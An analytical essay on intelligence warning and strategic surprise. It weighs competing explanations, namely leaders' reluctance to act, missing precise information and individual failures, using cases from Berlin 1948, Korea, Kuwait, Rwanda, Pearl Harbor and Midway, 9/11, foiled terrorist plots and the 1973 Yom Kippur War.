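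In their account, whether an observer recognises a signal depends on how strong the signal is against the noise, what the observer expects, and what he stands to gain or lose by recognising it. Psychologists can vary all three in a laboratory by asking a volunteer to listen to static through headphones and say whether it contains a faint tone. She reports more tones if the experimenter makes them louder. Even when the sound stays the same, she reports more if he tells her that most of the recordings contain a tone, and more again if he pays her for each one she catches and doesn't charge her for mistakes.

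Wohlstetter wrote mainly about noise and expectations. George and Holl give equal weight to rewards and costs, which affect a head of government differently from a volunteer listening for signals through headphones. The volunteer loses money only when she is wrong, but a president faces difficulties as soon as he accepts a warning, even a correct one. He has to decide how to respond, find the money or the troops, and perhaps admit that his present policy has failed. If that policy is a compromise that his advisers took months to reach, they will have to start the argument again. He therefore has a motive, which he may not be aware of, to ask for more proof of an unwelcome danger than of a welcome one.

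This puts leaders at odds with a maxim among people who work on preventing conflict, that with warning "the sooner the better". The maxim is partly right, because early in a dispute a government can send a mediator or offer a loan, while a few months later its only option may be to send soldiers. But leaders habitually postpone hard choices, and an early warning leaves them the most room to do so. The evidence is still weak, the deadline is distant, and waiting for more information looks prudent. Sometimes it is, because the danger passes. If it does not, the evidence improves while the milder options disappear. Believing the warning then means taking drastic action, which gives the leader a new reason to doubt it.

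Military planners have divided warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that this division gives policymakers a false sense of security. A leader who expects an unambiguous warning to follow can put off acting on an ambiguous one.

### Berlin, Korea and Kuwait

George and Holl apply the idea to four American surprises. In each, they look for the policy that Washington would have had to reconsider if it had believed the warning.

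The earliest case is the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. The American, British and French sectors of the city lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet occupation zone, and the Western powers had no written guarantee of access by road or rail. That spring they were planning a separate West German state with its own currency, which Moscow strongly opposed. In March the Soviet delegates walked out of the council through which the four powers governed Germany. On 1 April Soviet troops began to interfere with Western military trains, and for some days the Americans supplied their garrison by air. This interference was a clear warning of the full blockade that began on 24 June, when the Soviet authorities cut off all land and water routes.

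Taking the April incident seriously would have meant deciding whether Berlin was worth the risk of war. President Truman's advisers disagreed about that, and some in the Army thought the city impossible to hold. The alternative was to reconsider the plans for West Germany, which had taken long negotiations with London and Paris. So the government put off the question until the blockade left it no choice, and within days Truman decided to stay. The airlift that made this possible succeeded beyond almost anyone's expectations. It is difficult to show that the delay did much harm, although avoiding hard choices is poor practice. The delay may even have helped, since advisers asked in April, with no airlift to point to, might well have told Truman to leave.

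The surprise attack on South Korea in June 1950 did far more harm. The United States had decided not to defend the South. American troops had withdrawn in 1949, leaving the South Korean army with light weapons and little training, and in January 1950 the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, publicly described a line of defence in Asia that left Korea out. This policy was compatible with Truman's other positions on Korea only as long as nobody attacked. He had told Congress that democracy and communism were on trial there, and he had approved a document warning that Soviet control of the whole peninsula would threaten American interests.

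*Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) lists the warnings available before the North Korean invasion. On 10 May the South Korean Defence Ministry told a press conference that northern troops were massing at the border. In June the CIA and sources in the South reported that the North was clearing civilians from the border area, reserving all transport for the army and bringing up infantry and armour. On 20 June the CIA reported that North Korea could invade at any time, and Truman, Acheson and the Secretary of Defense received copies. If they had believed that an invasion was coming, they would have had to choose between publicly committing to fight for South Korea and publicly deciding to lose it.

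North Korea attacked on 25 June, and by the 30th Truman had authorised American ground troops. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, attributes the speed of the decision to Washington's view of the invasion as Soviet-backed Communist expansion. Washington reversed in five days a policy that months of reports had not led anyone to reconsider. This is good evidence for George and Holl, because if Truman was willing to fight once the attack came, he had much to gain from saying so beforehand. Stalin and Mao had approved the invasion that spring, and Mao had judged the South weak enough to conquer, but an American commitment might have changed their minds.

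But Rose's evidence also counts against the idea that leaders dismissed a correct estimate. The CIA's monthly reports had described the northern buildup and discounted an invasion. In a paper of 19 June, its analysts wrote that North Korea was a Soviet satellite with "no independent initiative", that it probably could not destroy the southern government without Soviet or Chinese help, and that Moscow would not give that help because it did not want a general war. The State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services agreed. Truman was therefore following his analysts' advice when he did nothing, because they had told him that North Korea was able to attack but very probably would not.

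By the autumn, American and allied forces under General Douglas MacArthur had routed the North Korean army, and Washington now meant to destroy it and unite Korea. China said repeatedly that it would not allow this. The acting chief of staff of its army told the Indian ambassador that China would never let American troops reach its territory, and India and Britain passed the message on. Soviet and Chinese contacts in Moscow told the British and Dutch ambassadors that China would intervene if foreign troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border. MacArthur's intelligence staff had estimated in August that China had 246,000 regular soldiers in Manchuria, near the Korean border. Acheson told reporters that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness".

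The Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered MacArthur to keep advancing as long as there was no threat of major Chinese or Soviet intervention, so anyone who accepted that the threat was real also had to accept that the advance must stop. MacArthur wanted very much to advance, and his opinion was among those that counted most. On 15 October, at about the time Chinese armies were entering Korea, he met Truman on Wake Island and told him there was little chance of a large Chinese intervention. Rose adds that intelligence chiefs in Washington and Tokyo had failed to alert either man before the meeting, so those present were not wholly to blame.

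By November the Americans had taken Chinese prisoners and received the committee warning that Grabo describes. The British government suggested leaving a buffer zone south of the Chinese border. Accepting that would have meant giving up, or at least postponing, the unification of Korea when victory seemed a few weeks away. MacArthur began his final offensive on 24 November, and the Chinese counterattack drove his forces out of the North.

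The Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the most recent of the four cases. Since the previous autumn, formal American policy had been to moderate Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, through trade, credits and political contact. In July he accused Kuwait of ruining Iraq by pumping too much oil, and moved several divisions of his best troops to the border. On 25 July the senior American intelligence officer for warning put the chance of an Iraqi operation at more than 60 per cent. On the same day the American ambassador told Saddam that her government took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. Iraq invaded on 2 August.

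To act on the warning, the administration would have had to stop courting Saddam and threaten him, and a serious threat required bases in Saudi Arabia, which had not offered any. The administration had reasonable grounds for holding back. The leaders of Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, who knew Saddam better than the Americans did, all thought he was bluffing to extract money and advised Washington to stay out. Their advice was also what an administration with a policy to protect would have wanted to hear, so it is difficult to say how much the policy influenced the decision to hold back. Kuwait still supports George and Holl's argument better than Korea in June does, because the official responsible for warning gave it a week in advance, with a numerical estimate.

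### Dangers to other people

George and Holl expect the gap between warning and response to be wider when the danger is not an attack on the state being warned. Their commission studied civil wars, massacres and collapsing states. A government that fears an attack on itself has a strong reason to believe the warning, because its own survival is at stake. It has much less at stake in a massacre abroad, but would still have to pay for troops and answer for any casualties if it intervened. The signals are also usually weaker, because there is no enemy army to photograph and many countries show similar signs of strain in any given year, most of which do not collapse.

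In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the United Nations force in Rwanda, reported that an informant had told him of arms caches and plans to kill members of the Tutsi minority. His superiors in New York refused him permission to seize the weapons. The genocide began in April. For weeks American officials avoided the word "genocide", partly out of concern that using it might oblige them to act. The United States had lost soldiers in Somalia the year before and was adopting strict limits on its support for peacekeeping, which a large mission to Rwanda would have forced it to reconsider immediately. The officials' choice of words is unusually direct evidence of the mechanism that George and Holl describe, because it shows them avoiding recognition itself.

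Forecasts of civil conflict have improved since then, but responses have improved much less. The NYU Center on International Cooperation finds that early warning systems "rarely catalyse timely political action", even when they are robust, and seldom come with a set of preventive actions. Without the prepared responses that Wohlstetter recommended, believing a warning places a greater burden on leaders.

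### Telling judgment from denial

A government can think a warning quite likely to be true and still sensibly do nothing, because a response would do more harm than it prevented, would provoke the threatened action, or can wait without loss. Scholars mostly study disasters, so such decisions are easy to mistake for denial. Betts's notes include a story about a British Foreign Office official who retired in 1950 after 47 years. He supposedly said that worriers had come to him every year with predictions of war, and that he had denied it each time and been wrong only twice.

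A British official who dismissed every warning of war over half a century was wrong only twice, about the two world wars. His method was almost always right but would have been useless for deciding when Britain should arm. A colleague who believed every warning would have had the country mobilising for most of that period, and people would soon have stopped listening to him. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, predicted a war in May 1973 that did not come, and in October he found that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. A correct warning can also damage a forecaster's credibility, because if the defender prepares and the attacker then calls off his plans, the forecast looks false.

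What leaders said and did beforehand therefore helps show whether they were in denial, while the outcome does not. A leader who has weighed the consequences of acting can admit that the event may well happen, whereas one in denial says that it will not, and his estimate of the probability is suspiciously convenient for his policy. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American officials predicted the attack in public, and the head of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver a warning in person. A former participant complains in The Cipher Brief that the policy response did not match the clarity of the forecast. That may be a fair criticism, but President Biden was not in denial. He believed the warning and had openly ruled out sending troops to fight Russia in Ukraine.

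A commander who thinks an attack unlikely but possible will still take precautions that require little sacrifice, so their absence is another clue to what he believed. In November 1950 MacArthur's two main forces advanced towards the Chinese border separately, with a wide stretch of mountains between them. He could have closed the gap, or paused on a line that was easier to defend, without giving up the unification of Korea for good. His failure to do either suggests that he thought he was taking little risk.

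*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses documents from the time to show that Truman's officials became more worried about Chinese intervention in Korea during 1950. Between early July and late August, five National Security Council reports moved from hardly mentioning intervention to calling it possible, then an "immediate" possibility, and then a "strong" one. From mid-September to mid-October, Truman and Acheson grew more concerned even as they became more committed to their policy of uniting Korea. This evidence conflicts with the view, often put forward by historians and psychologists, that the government became increasingly deaf to warnings that autumn as its commitment grew. Officials took in the warnings but did not find them strong enough to change course.

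It is harder to settle why the warning was not enough, because the documents would look much the same under either of two explanations. The leaders' estimate of the danger may have risen but stayed below the level at which stopping would have made sense. Or they may have demanded stronger proof as the advance succeeded and stopping became more painful.

One way round this problem is to look at people who had the same information as the leaders but less to lose by believing it. CIA analysts were not running the war and had not promised victory. If leaders disbelieved the warnings mainly because they had much to lose by reopening the policy, the analysts should have seen the danger sooner. But on 12 October they judged full Chinese intervention "not probable in 1950" unless Moscow had decided on a global war. They were right that Stalin was wary of one, since he had just asked Mao to avoid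 a large offensive against American troops, but wrong to think that the decision to intervene was his. The next day, the Chinese leadership resolved to go in even without Soviet support. The few who came closest to the truth were diplomats and analysts in the State Department, who themselves worked for the administration that had the policy to protect.

Mistaken expectations therefore explain more of the Korean surprises than the drawbacks of acting do, although Korea is a standard example of leaders who would not listen. The two causes partly overlap. Rose thinks the anti-Communist accusations of those years silenced American scholars of China who could have told the government that Beijing would not let Moscow control its national interests. If he is right, the mistaken belief survived partly because contradicting it could end a career, so analysts, like leaders, had something to lose.

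The argument from response is strongest for Kuwait and Rwanda, where someone with the standing to give a specific warning gave one and the recipients had visible reasons for not wanting it. Its supporters disagree about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The E-International Relations essay interprets the record much as Davis did and calls the attacks a failure of policy, noting that the Cabinet did not take up a new draft policy on al-Qaeda until 4 September. But Dujmovic reports that Betts himself thought the main intelligence failure before the attacks was "insufficient collection of unambiguous information".

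## The case that precise information was missing

Other scholars had already made Betts's complaint, that the agencies collected too little unambiguous information, about Pearl Harbor. Kahn (1991), in *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor*, argued that the Americans had no intercept or agent's report saying that Japan would attack Hawaii. The signals Wohlstetter collected mostly showed that war was near, which Washington already believed, so a cleverer analyst could have learned little more from them. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, proposed only remedies that would have gathered more information: spies in Japan, reconnaissance flights, listening posts on ships and a far larger codebreaking staff.

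### What Americans could read in 1941

MAGIC covered only diplomatic messages. The fleet sent its orders in a separate system that the Americans called JN-25. A Japanese clerk looked up each word's five-digit number in a code book, then added a number from a second book of random digits, dropping any carried tens. If the code book gave 23457 for "carrier" and the next random number was 61825, he transmitted 84272. An American codebreaker had to find several messages that used the same stretch of the second book, remove the random numbers, and then work out what each remaining number meant. This required many messages, and the Japanese navy sent comparatively few in peacetime.

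By most estimates, Americans had read about a tenth of the JN-25 messages, usually only in part, by the time the Japanese changed the system again in the first days of December 1941. They read almost none of the messages while they were still current. Only a few people in Washington worked on the code. Station HYPO, the U.S. Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii, was working on a different code, used by Japanese admirals, and never broke it.

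At the end of the war, US Navy codebreakers went back to the intercepts from the autumn of 1941 and decrypted them for the first time. This counts against the minority of historians who believe that Americans could read much more of JN-25 than the Navy later admitted. According to Parker's history, the codebreakers found nearly 200 messages, out of more than 26,000, that bore on the Hawaiian operation, including some about refuelling at sea. None named Pearl Harbor, and Japanese commanders had given out the detailed orders in person.

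Parker thinks these messages might have prevented the disaster if the Navy had put more people on the code in 1941. This only partly supports Kahn. The codebreakers of 1945 had four years of practice and had learned much of the code from wartime traffic that did not exist before the attack. The decrypts would also have been a stronger signal but not an explicit one, because an analyst in November 1941 would still have had to guess where a fleet that practised refuelling was going.

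The best evidence against Kahn is Tokyo's request to its Honolulu consulate for a harbour grid, although the request did not mention an attack.

### Midway as a comparison

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, tested the idea by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, fought six months later. The cases are unusually similar because in both, the same Japanese carrier force set out to surprise the same American fleet, and Edwin Layton was the fleet's intelligence officer. But before Midway, the Americans knew far more about Japanese plans.

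After Pearl Harbor, Joseph Rochefort's unit in Hawaii turned to JN-25, and the war gave it plenty of messages to work with. Breaking the code still took months, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. Even in the spring of 1942, the team could read only a small portion of what it intercepted, according to *The Battle of Midway* (2025) on the website Station HYPO. That was enough for daily assessments, which pointed to a large operation in the central Pacific and the Aleutian Islands. Analysts reconstructed the Japanese map grid and found that "AF", the main target in the messages, was Midway, a small American base north-west of Hawaii.

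The Navy's codebreaking office in Washington disagreed and favoured a target further north. To settle the matter, Rochefort's colleagues had the garrison at Midway send an uncoded radio message saying it was short of fresh water. A Japanese message soon reported that AF had a water problem. Layton then made a very nearly correct forecast of when and where the carriers would appear, nine days before an American aircraft sighted them.

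Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, accepted Rochefort's reading. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) gives the argument for this. The Navy might look silly if it prepared and no attack came, but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations, whereas it would have no excuse if the Japanese came and it had not prepared. Nimitz recalled one carrier group from the South Pacific, hurried repairs on the carrier *Yorktown*, and put more aircraft on Midway than its airfield was meant to hold. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own. Laurance Safford had run the Washington office until rivals displaced him early in 1942, so he was not a neutral witness, but nobody disputes the movements of the ships.

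It is less clear how much of the victory the warning explains. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* raises the question of how much Japanese doctrine and planning contributed to Japan's defeat. That matters little to Levite's argument, which requires only that the defender was ready. The warning also depended partly on luck. The Japanese had planned to replace the code weeks earlier, and if they had not delayed, Rochefort could have read almost none of their messages in May.

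Levite concluded that surprise depends mainly on the quality of the information. If he is right, the disbelief that Betts emphasises results largely from poor evidence, and leaders who receive good evidence will usually act on it.

Betts answered in a journal article, *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). He objected mainly that the two cases differed in more than the information. In 1941 Americans had to judge whether Japan would begin a war with them at all, and a wrong move might have started one. By May 1942 they were already at war, so Nimitz did not run that risk. Everyone expected the Japanese fleet to attack something soon, and Nimitz knew from Pearl Harbor what its carriers could do. Betts also thought that two battles in one ocean were a weak basis for a general theory, since the victims of many other surprise attacks had much more warning than Kimmel did. Levite replied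 in the same issue.

A later comparison by Azar Gat, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2024), gives Betts some support. Gat finds that every strategic surprise at the start of a twentieth-century war succeeded, while surprises during wars had a mixed record. Midway, which came during a war, would then be one of the easier surprises to avert. But Gat's choice of cases may partly explain his finding. If a warned defender mobilises and the attacker gives up, no war begins and the case is not counted. Barnea (2025), replying to Gat, points to warnings that averted surprise even though they rested on analysts' assessments rather than concrete information. These cases are a problem for Levite too, because they suggest that an analyst can sometimes persuade a government without a source like JN-25.

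Both sides agree that the Americans knew much more before Midway than before Pearl Harbor, but they disagree about whether Kimmel, still at peace and expecting war elsewhere, would have moved his fleet based on fragments of intelligence like Rochefort's.

### Dahl's two conditions

Erik Dahl, a retired American naval intelligence officer, argues in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that governments prevent attacks when they have precise, tactical warning and leaders who are receptive to it. General warning of a growing threat is usually available but, in his view, seldom enough to prevent an attack. He therefore rejects the familiar idea that governments fail because nobody "connects the dots". He thinks more imaginative analysis will not help if the important information is missing.

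His case studies cover Pearl Harbor, Midway, several terrorist plots and, more briefly, nine other cases from Korea in 1950 to Kuwait in 1990. On Pearl Harbor, he agrees with Kahn, against Wohlstetter, that precise information was missing, but he also finds that the commanders were unreceptive. Moretti, in *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks*, quotes his judgment that neither the main decision-makers nor senior intelligence officials truly believed the Japanese navy could attack Hawaii.

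Readers have drawn opposite lessons from Dahl's comparison of Pearl Harbor and Midway, because both the available information and the commanders' receptivity to it changed between the two battles. Reinhold, reviewing *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, stresses the specific information that Nimitz had and Kimmel lacked. Sculerati, reviewing the same book, understands Dahl to say that information was available, analysed and presented in both cases, and that the main difference was the commanders' receptivity. The comparison cannot show which change mattered more, for much the same reason that Betts gave in 1989.

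Two terrorist cases show how closely the conditions depend on each other. In February 1993 Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center in New York. That June the FBI arrested a related group as its members mixed fuel and fertiliser in steel drums to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two road tunnels and other landmarks. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, Dahl points out that the same agencies failed in February and succeeded in June without being reorganised. The FBI had an informant among the plotters, and the first bombing had made senior officials ready to listen.

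The informant, Emad Salem, had worked for the FBI inside the same circle in 1992. The Bureau dropped him that summer after a dispute over whether he would wear a recording device, and took him back after the bombing. It lacked precise information in February partly because it had not thought the source worth keeping. A government's knowledge depends on which threats already worry it enough to investigate, so information can be missing because officials did not believe in the threat.

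The 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania are harder for the theory to explain. Officials knew that al-Qaeda was hostile and active in Nairobi. In November 1997 an Egyptian walked into the embassy there and described a plan to attack it with a truck bomb, but the CIA doubted his reliability. His warning gave a target and a method but no date. The theory has no rule for how much an analyst should discount a doubtful source, so it is unclear whether the warning counts as precise.

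Burkett (2017), in *Constructing Cassandra*, a review for the CIA's journal, similarly objects that when leaders reject a warning, Dahl tends to conclude that it was not clear or specific enough, and so blames the intelligence services even when they were right. Dahl anticipates the complaint that his standard is too high, and answers that a successful attack does as much harm whether or not intelligence officers predicted it. That is a fair reason to call the result a failure, but it does not help explain the failure. If researchers judge how specific a warning was only after seeing how leaders responded, no rejected warning can count against the theory.

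Reinhold adds that some of the nine shorter cases hardly test this argument. For example, it is unclear what Lyndon Johnson could have done to prevent the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, even with precise information.

### The plots that failed

Most of Dahl's evidence about success comes from terrorism. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010, using press reports, government statements and court records. The appendix to his 2013 book extends the list to 2012, for a total of 227. He counts a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it killed none of its intended victims and caused no significant destruction. He leaves out Iraq and Afghanistan, hoaxes, and people charged only with supporting a terrorist organisation.

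Fifteen of the 176 plots were attempted but failed, such as the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. Plotters called off another nine, and what happened in 24 others is unclear from the public record. Police, intelligence or security officials stopped the remaining 128, often by more than one means, so the columns below add up to more than the number of plots.

| What helped to stop the plot | Inside the US (89 plots) | Abroad (39 plots) |
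|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations overseas | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted calls, emails and internet activity | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police or border officers | 8 | 1 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats made by the plotters themselves | 5 | 0 |

Informants, undercover agents and tips helped in about three-quarters of the domestic cases. In January 2006 a group of men in New Jersey took a videotape to an electronics shop to have it copied to a DVD. A clerk saw the men on the tape chanting and firing what he took to be automatic rifles, and called the police. The FBI placed two informants among the men and watched them for 15 months, until they tried to buy machine guns for an attack on the Army base at Fort Dix. The clerk supplied the first precise report,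 and the investigators kept collecting until they knew what the group intended, without having to pick out a faint pattern from thousands of reports.

The numbers have several weaknesses, and Dahl admits the main ones. Some plotters were dreamers who would never have attacked anybody. Six Yemeni-Americans from Lackawanna, New York, appear on lists of foiled plots because they had trained in an al-Qaeda camp, but they were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them. Defence lawyers often argue that an informant talked the defendants into the crime, and where that is true, the informant helped create the plot he exposed. The list also omits successes that remain secret.

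Sculerati suggests that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police need evidence that will convince a court and may set vague reports aside. If so, precise information will turn up in nearly every foiled plot partly because police cannot make an arrest without it. A general warning may lead a city to put barriers round a building, and a would-be bomber may then give up, leaving no arrest and no plot for researchers to count. Dahl's list is good evidence about how officials stop particular conspirators, but it probably understates what general warnings can do.

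### The summer of 2001

The months before 11 September 2001 are a good test because general warning was plentiful. Washington received many reports of a coming al-Qaeda attack, and George Tenet, the head of the CIA, later recalled that "the system was blinking red". Most of the reports pointed to targets abroad. On 6 August, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence brief reported that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. It mentioned activity consistent with preparations for hijacking, but gave no date or specific plan. According to an account of a talk by Dahl, published by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, the Federal Aviation Administration had also been warned that terrorists might use hijacked airliners as bombs. The agency had no solid evidence and was not convinced.

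Dahl considers this a collection failure, made worse by leaders who were not paying enough attention. Moretti quotes the political scientist Daniel Byman, who similarly saw both a forceful general warning from Tenet and a failure to learn the specifics. Byman also thought policymakers misjudged the danger more badly than intelligence analysts did.

Amy Zegart, an American scholar of intelligence, reads the same record differently. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she counted 23 chances to disrupt the plot, eleven at the CIA and twelve at the FBI, and found that the agencies missed them all. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. By March it knew that another man from the meeting, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put the two men on the government's watchlist until late August 2001.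 The FBI then gave the search for Mihdhar low priority and assigned it to an inexperienced agent. Both men were on the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned that bin Laden might be sending followers to American flying schools, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flying student who had alarmed his instructors, but nobody connected the two reports.

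Zegart blames the organizations more than the individuals. The Belfer Center brief quotes her as writing that "organizational deficiencies were the root cause of 11 September". The CIA had no habit of telling the FBI about suspects who entered the country, and the FBI rewarded agents for solving crimes that had already happened.

Dahl's and Zegart's accounts are more compatible than they first appear. None of the 23 occasions gave anyone the date, the targets and the method, but most were chances to find out more. If the FBI had followed Mihdhar and Hazmi, it might have discovered the others, much as it discovered the plans of Najibullah Zazi in 2009. British intelligence had intercepted an email that led to him, and American agents watched him for months before he drove to New York with plans to bomb the subway. Dahl's claim that precise information was missing in 2001 is therefore consistent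 with Zegart's explanation of why it was missing. They disagree mainly about the remedy. Zegart expects little improvement unless the agencies change their structure and incentives, while Dahl points to the FBI's success in June 1993 as evidence that they can succeed without new structures if officials take the threat seriously.

Her count alone does not establish whether the agencies were unusually careless with these leads, because investigators identified the 23 occasions after the attack, by working backwards from the hijackers. Judging that would require knowing how the agencies treated the many similar leads that came to nothing, and how often following one up stopped an attack.

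### Why successes have to be compared

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures for the CIA, criticized official inquiries, including those into the estimate of Iraq's weapons, for examining only failures. Inquiries usually find that analysts relied on prior assumptions and discounted awkward reports, but analysts who turn out to be right do the same, so these habits cannot explain the failures. The same problem applies to the signals that investigators find in the files after every disaster, because the files from quiet months contain signals too. In his endorsement of Dahl's 2013 book, Jervis praised it for looking at successes as well as failures.

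The collection of foiled plots has the opposite defect. It contains only successes, so it cannot show whether informants and tips were just as common before attacks that went ahead. Tips did precede some of those attacks. In 2011, after a tip from Russia, the FBI interviewed one of the two men who would bomb the Boston Marathon in 2013, then closed the inquiry.

A newer collection, START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017, including attacks that succeeded. *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks*, a summary of the same project, reports that the authorities wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent of the American plots, mostly through surveillance or informants who entered early. Tips from the community started the investigation in 13 cases, and tips from family members in three. These figures agree with Dahl's.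 To test his theory, researchers would also have to compare how much the authorities knew about the plots they foiled with how much they knew about the attacks they failed to stop.

Evidence from outside terrorism is thinner. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a book of 16 recent cases, including cyberattacks, the pandemic and floods in Pakistan, and finds that none contradicts Dahl. The chapters are short and rely on public sources, so they can seldom show what the intelligence services knew. In one case, general warning mattered more than Dahl allows. Norwegian officials had long been warned that hostile states might buy sensitive companies, and the government passed a law in response. When a Russian-linked firm tried to buy an engine maker in Bergen, officials could use that law to stop the sale. By contrast, Copple cites Korea, Afghanistan and the 1968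 Tet offensive in Vietnam as cases in which leaders did not widely recognise unambiguous warning.

If noise is the main obstacle, many successes should come from people who pieced together scattered and ambiguous reports. If governments instead lack precise information, nearly every success should include a precise report, and good analysis of vague ones should rarely be enough. The terrorist plots fit the second pattern. The discovery of missiles in Cuba fits both, because Carroll's analysis of a few weak reports showed the Americans where to collect better evidence.

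For failures, the most direct test would be to give the whole file from November 1941, with the names changed, to analysts who do not recognise it, along with files from months when no attack came. If they identified both the right month and the right target more often than chance, the information was sufficient, and noise or poor distribution kept people from using it in 1941. If they did no better than chance, Kahn was right. Researchers could test Dahl's theory similarly by having people grade how specific each warning was before they learn how leaders responded. The strongest tests of his theory would be cases in which a government held a warning of the place, the method and roughly the time. The best-documented candidates come from Israel.

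## The case that particular people and institutions failed: Israel in 1973 and 2023

Israel has twice had the kind of specific warning that Dahl considers necessary, and both times it was still unprepared for the attack. Early on 6 October 1973, a spy told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. From May 2022, Israeli officers had a detailed Hamas plan for overrunning the border with Gaza, and on 7 October 2023 Hamas carried it out.

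Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, is the leading defender of the view that many surprises result from avoidable errors by identifiable people. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) and later work, he argues that the evidence in 1973 was good enough to justify calling up the reserves earlier, and that a few officers in military intelligence kept it from prompting that decision.

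### The conception of 1973

Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. A small regular army held the new lines, and the defence plan assumed that military intelligence, known as Aman, would give 48 hours' notice to call up the reserves. Aman's officers were confident of this because they believed, in what Israelis later called "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, write that Israelis expected Egypt to need at least a decade.

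The conception began as good intelligence, based largely on Egyptian documents from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser who was selling secrets to the Mossad. But in October 1972 Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, told his generals that he would fight a limited war with the weapons he had. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could protect an army that crossed the Suez Canal and stopped a few miles beyond it, so he no longer needed to match the Israeli air force. Marwan reported this too, but Aman kept the conception.

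Evidence against it accumulated quickly in the last two weeks. Brookings' *Enigma* opens its account on 25 September, when King Hussein of Jordan secretly met the prime minister, Golda Meir, at the Mossad guesthouse north of Tel Aviv and told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Aman thought the Syrians might instead have deployed because they feared another blow after Israel shot down about a dozen of their fighters on 13 September.

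On 1 October Egypt began a large exercise along the canal. Over the next few days Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, wrote two reports arguing that the exercise was a cover for a real assault. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, did not pass them on.

The signs became harder to explain on the 4th and 5th. The Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, and aerial photographs showed the strongest Egyptian deployment yet on the canal. On the 5th Israel intercepted an Iraqi diplomatic message from Moscow reporting that the families were leaving because Egypt and Syria were about to go to war. In its written estimate that day, Aman described many of the preparations but rated the probability that Egypt meant to fight as low. David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on its highest alert but did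 not call up the reserves.

### What Eli Zeira did

Major General Eli Zeira, who had been head of Aman for a year, held back the Iraqi message overnight. Elazar testified after the war that he would have mobilised if he had seen it.

Bar-Joseph attaches even more importance to what Israelis call the "special means of collection", listening devices that the army had secretly planted on Egyptian communication lines. The devices could pick up orders that the Egyptians would never send by radio, but the Egyptians might discover the devices if Israel used them too freely. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that from June 1973 Aman turned them on only every few weeks, for a maintenance test of a few hours, and that only Zeira could order their use. Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded the listening unit, said afterwards that in the first days of October he had asked for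 the devices to be turned on and Zeira had refused.

Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, used newly declassified documents to show that Israel's leaders had different understandings of whether the devices were working. A commander who hears no talk of war from devices of that quality has good reason to think that no war is coming, but only if they are switched on. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought that they were on and took the silence as reassurance. For Bar-Joseph, this is the missing link between the wealth of information Israel had and its decision not to mobilise.

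The last warning came from Marwan. On the night of 4 October he telephoned his handler, used a code word for war and asked to meet the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir. Zamir told Zeira about the call and flew to London, but Marwan had already given dates for an attack that never came, and Zeira did not change his estimate. Zamir's report that the attack would begin at sunset reached Tel Aviv shortly before four in the morning on the 6th. Meir approved a full call-up that morning. The attack came just before two in the afternoon, when fewer than 500 soldiers were holding the forts along the canal. Even so, the newly called-up reservists helped stop the Syrian tanks on the Golan Heights the next day. This supports Dahl, since leaders who had hesitated for a week acted within hours once they had a precise report.

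The record establishes the low estimate, the delay of the Iraqi message, Zeira's control of the devices and the fate of Siman-Tov's reports. In April 1974 the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended that Elazar leave his post, along with Zeira and three other intelligence officers.

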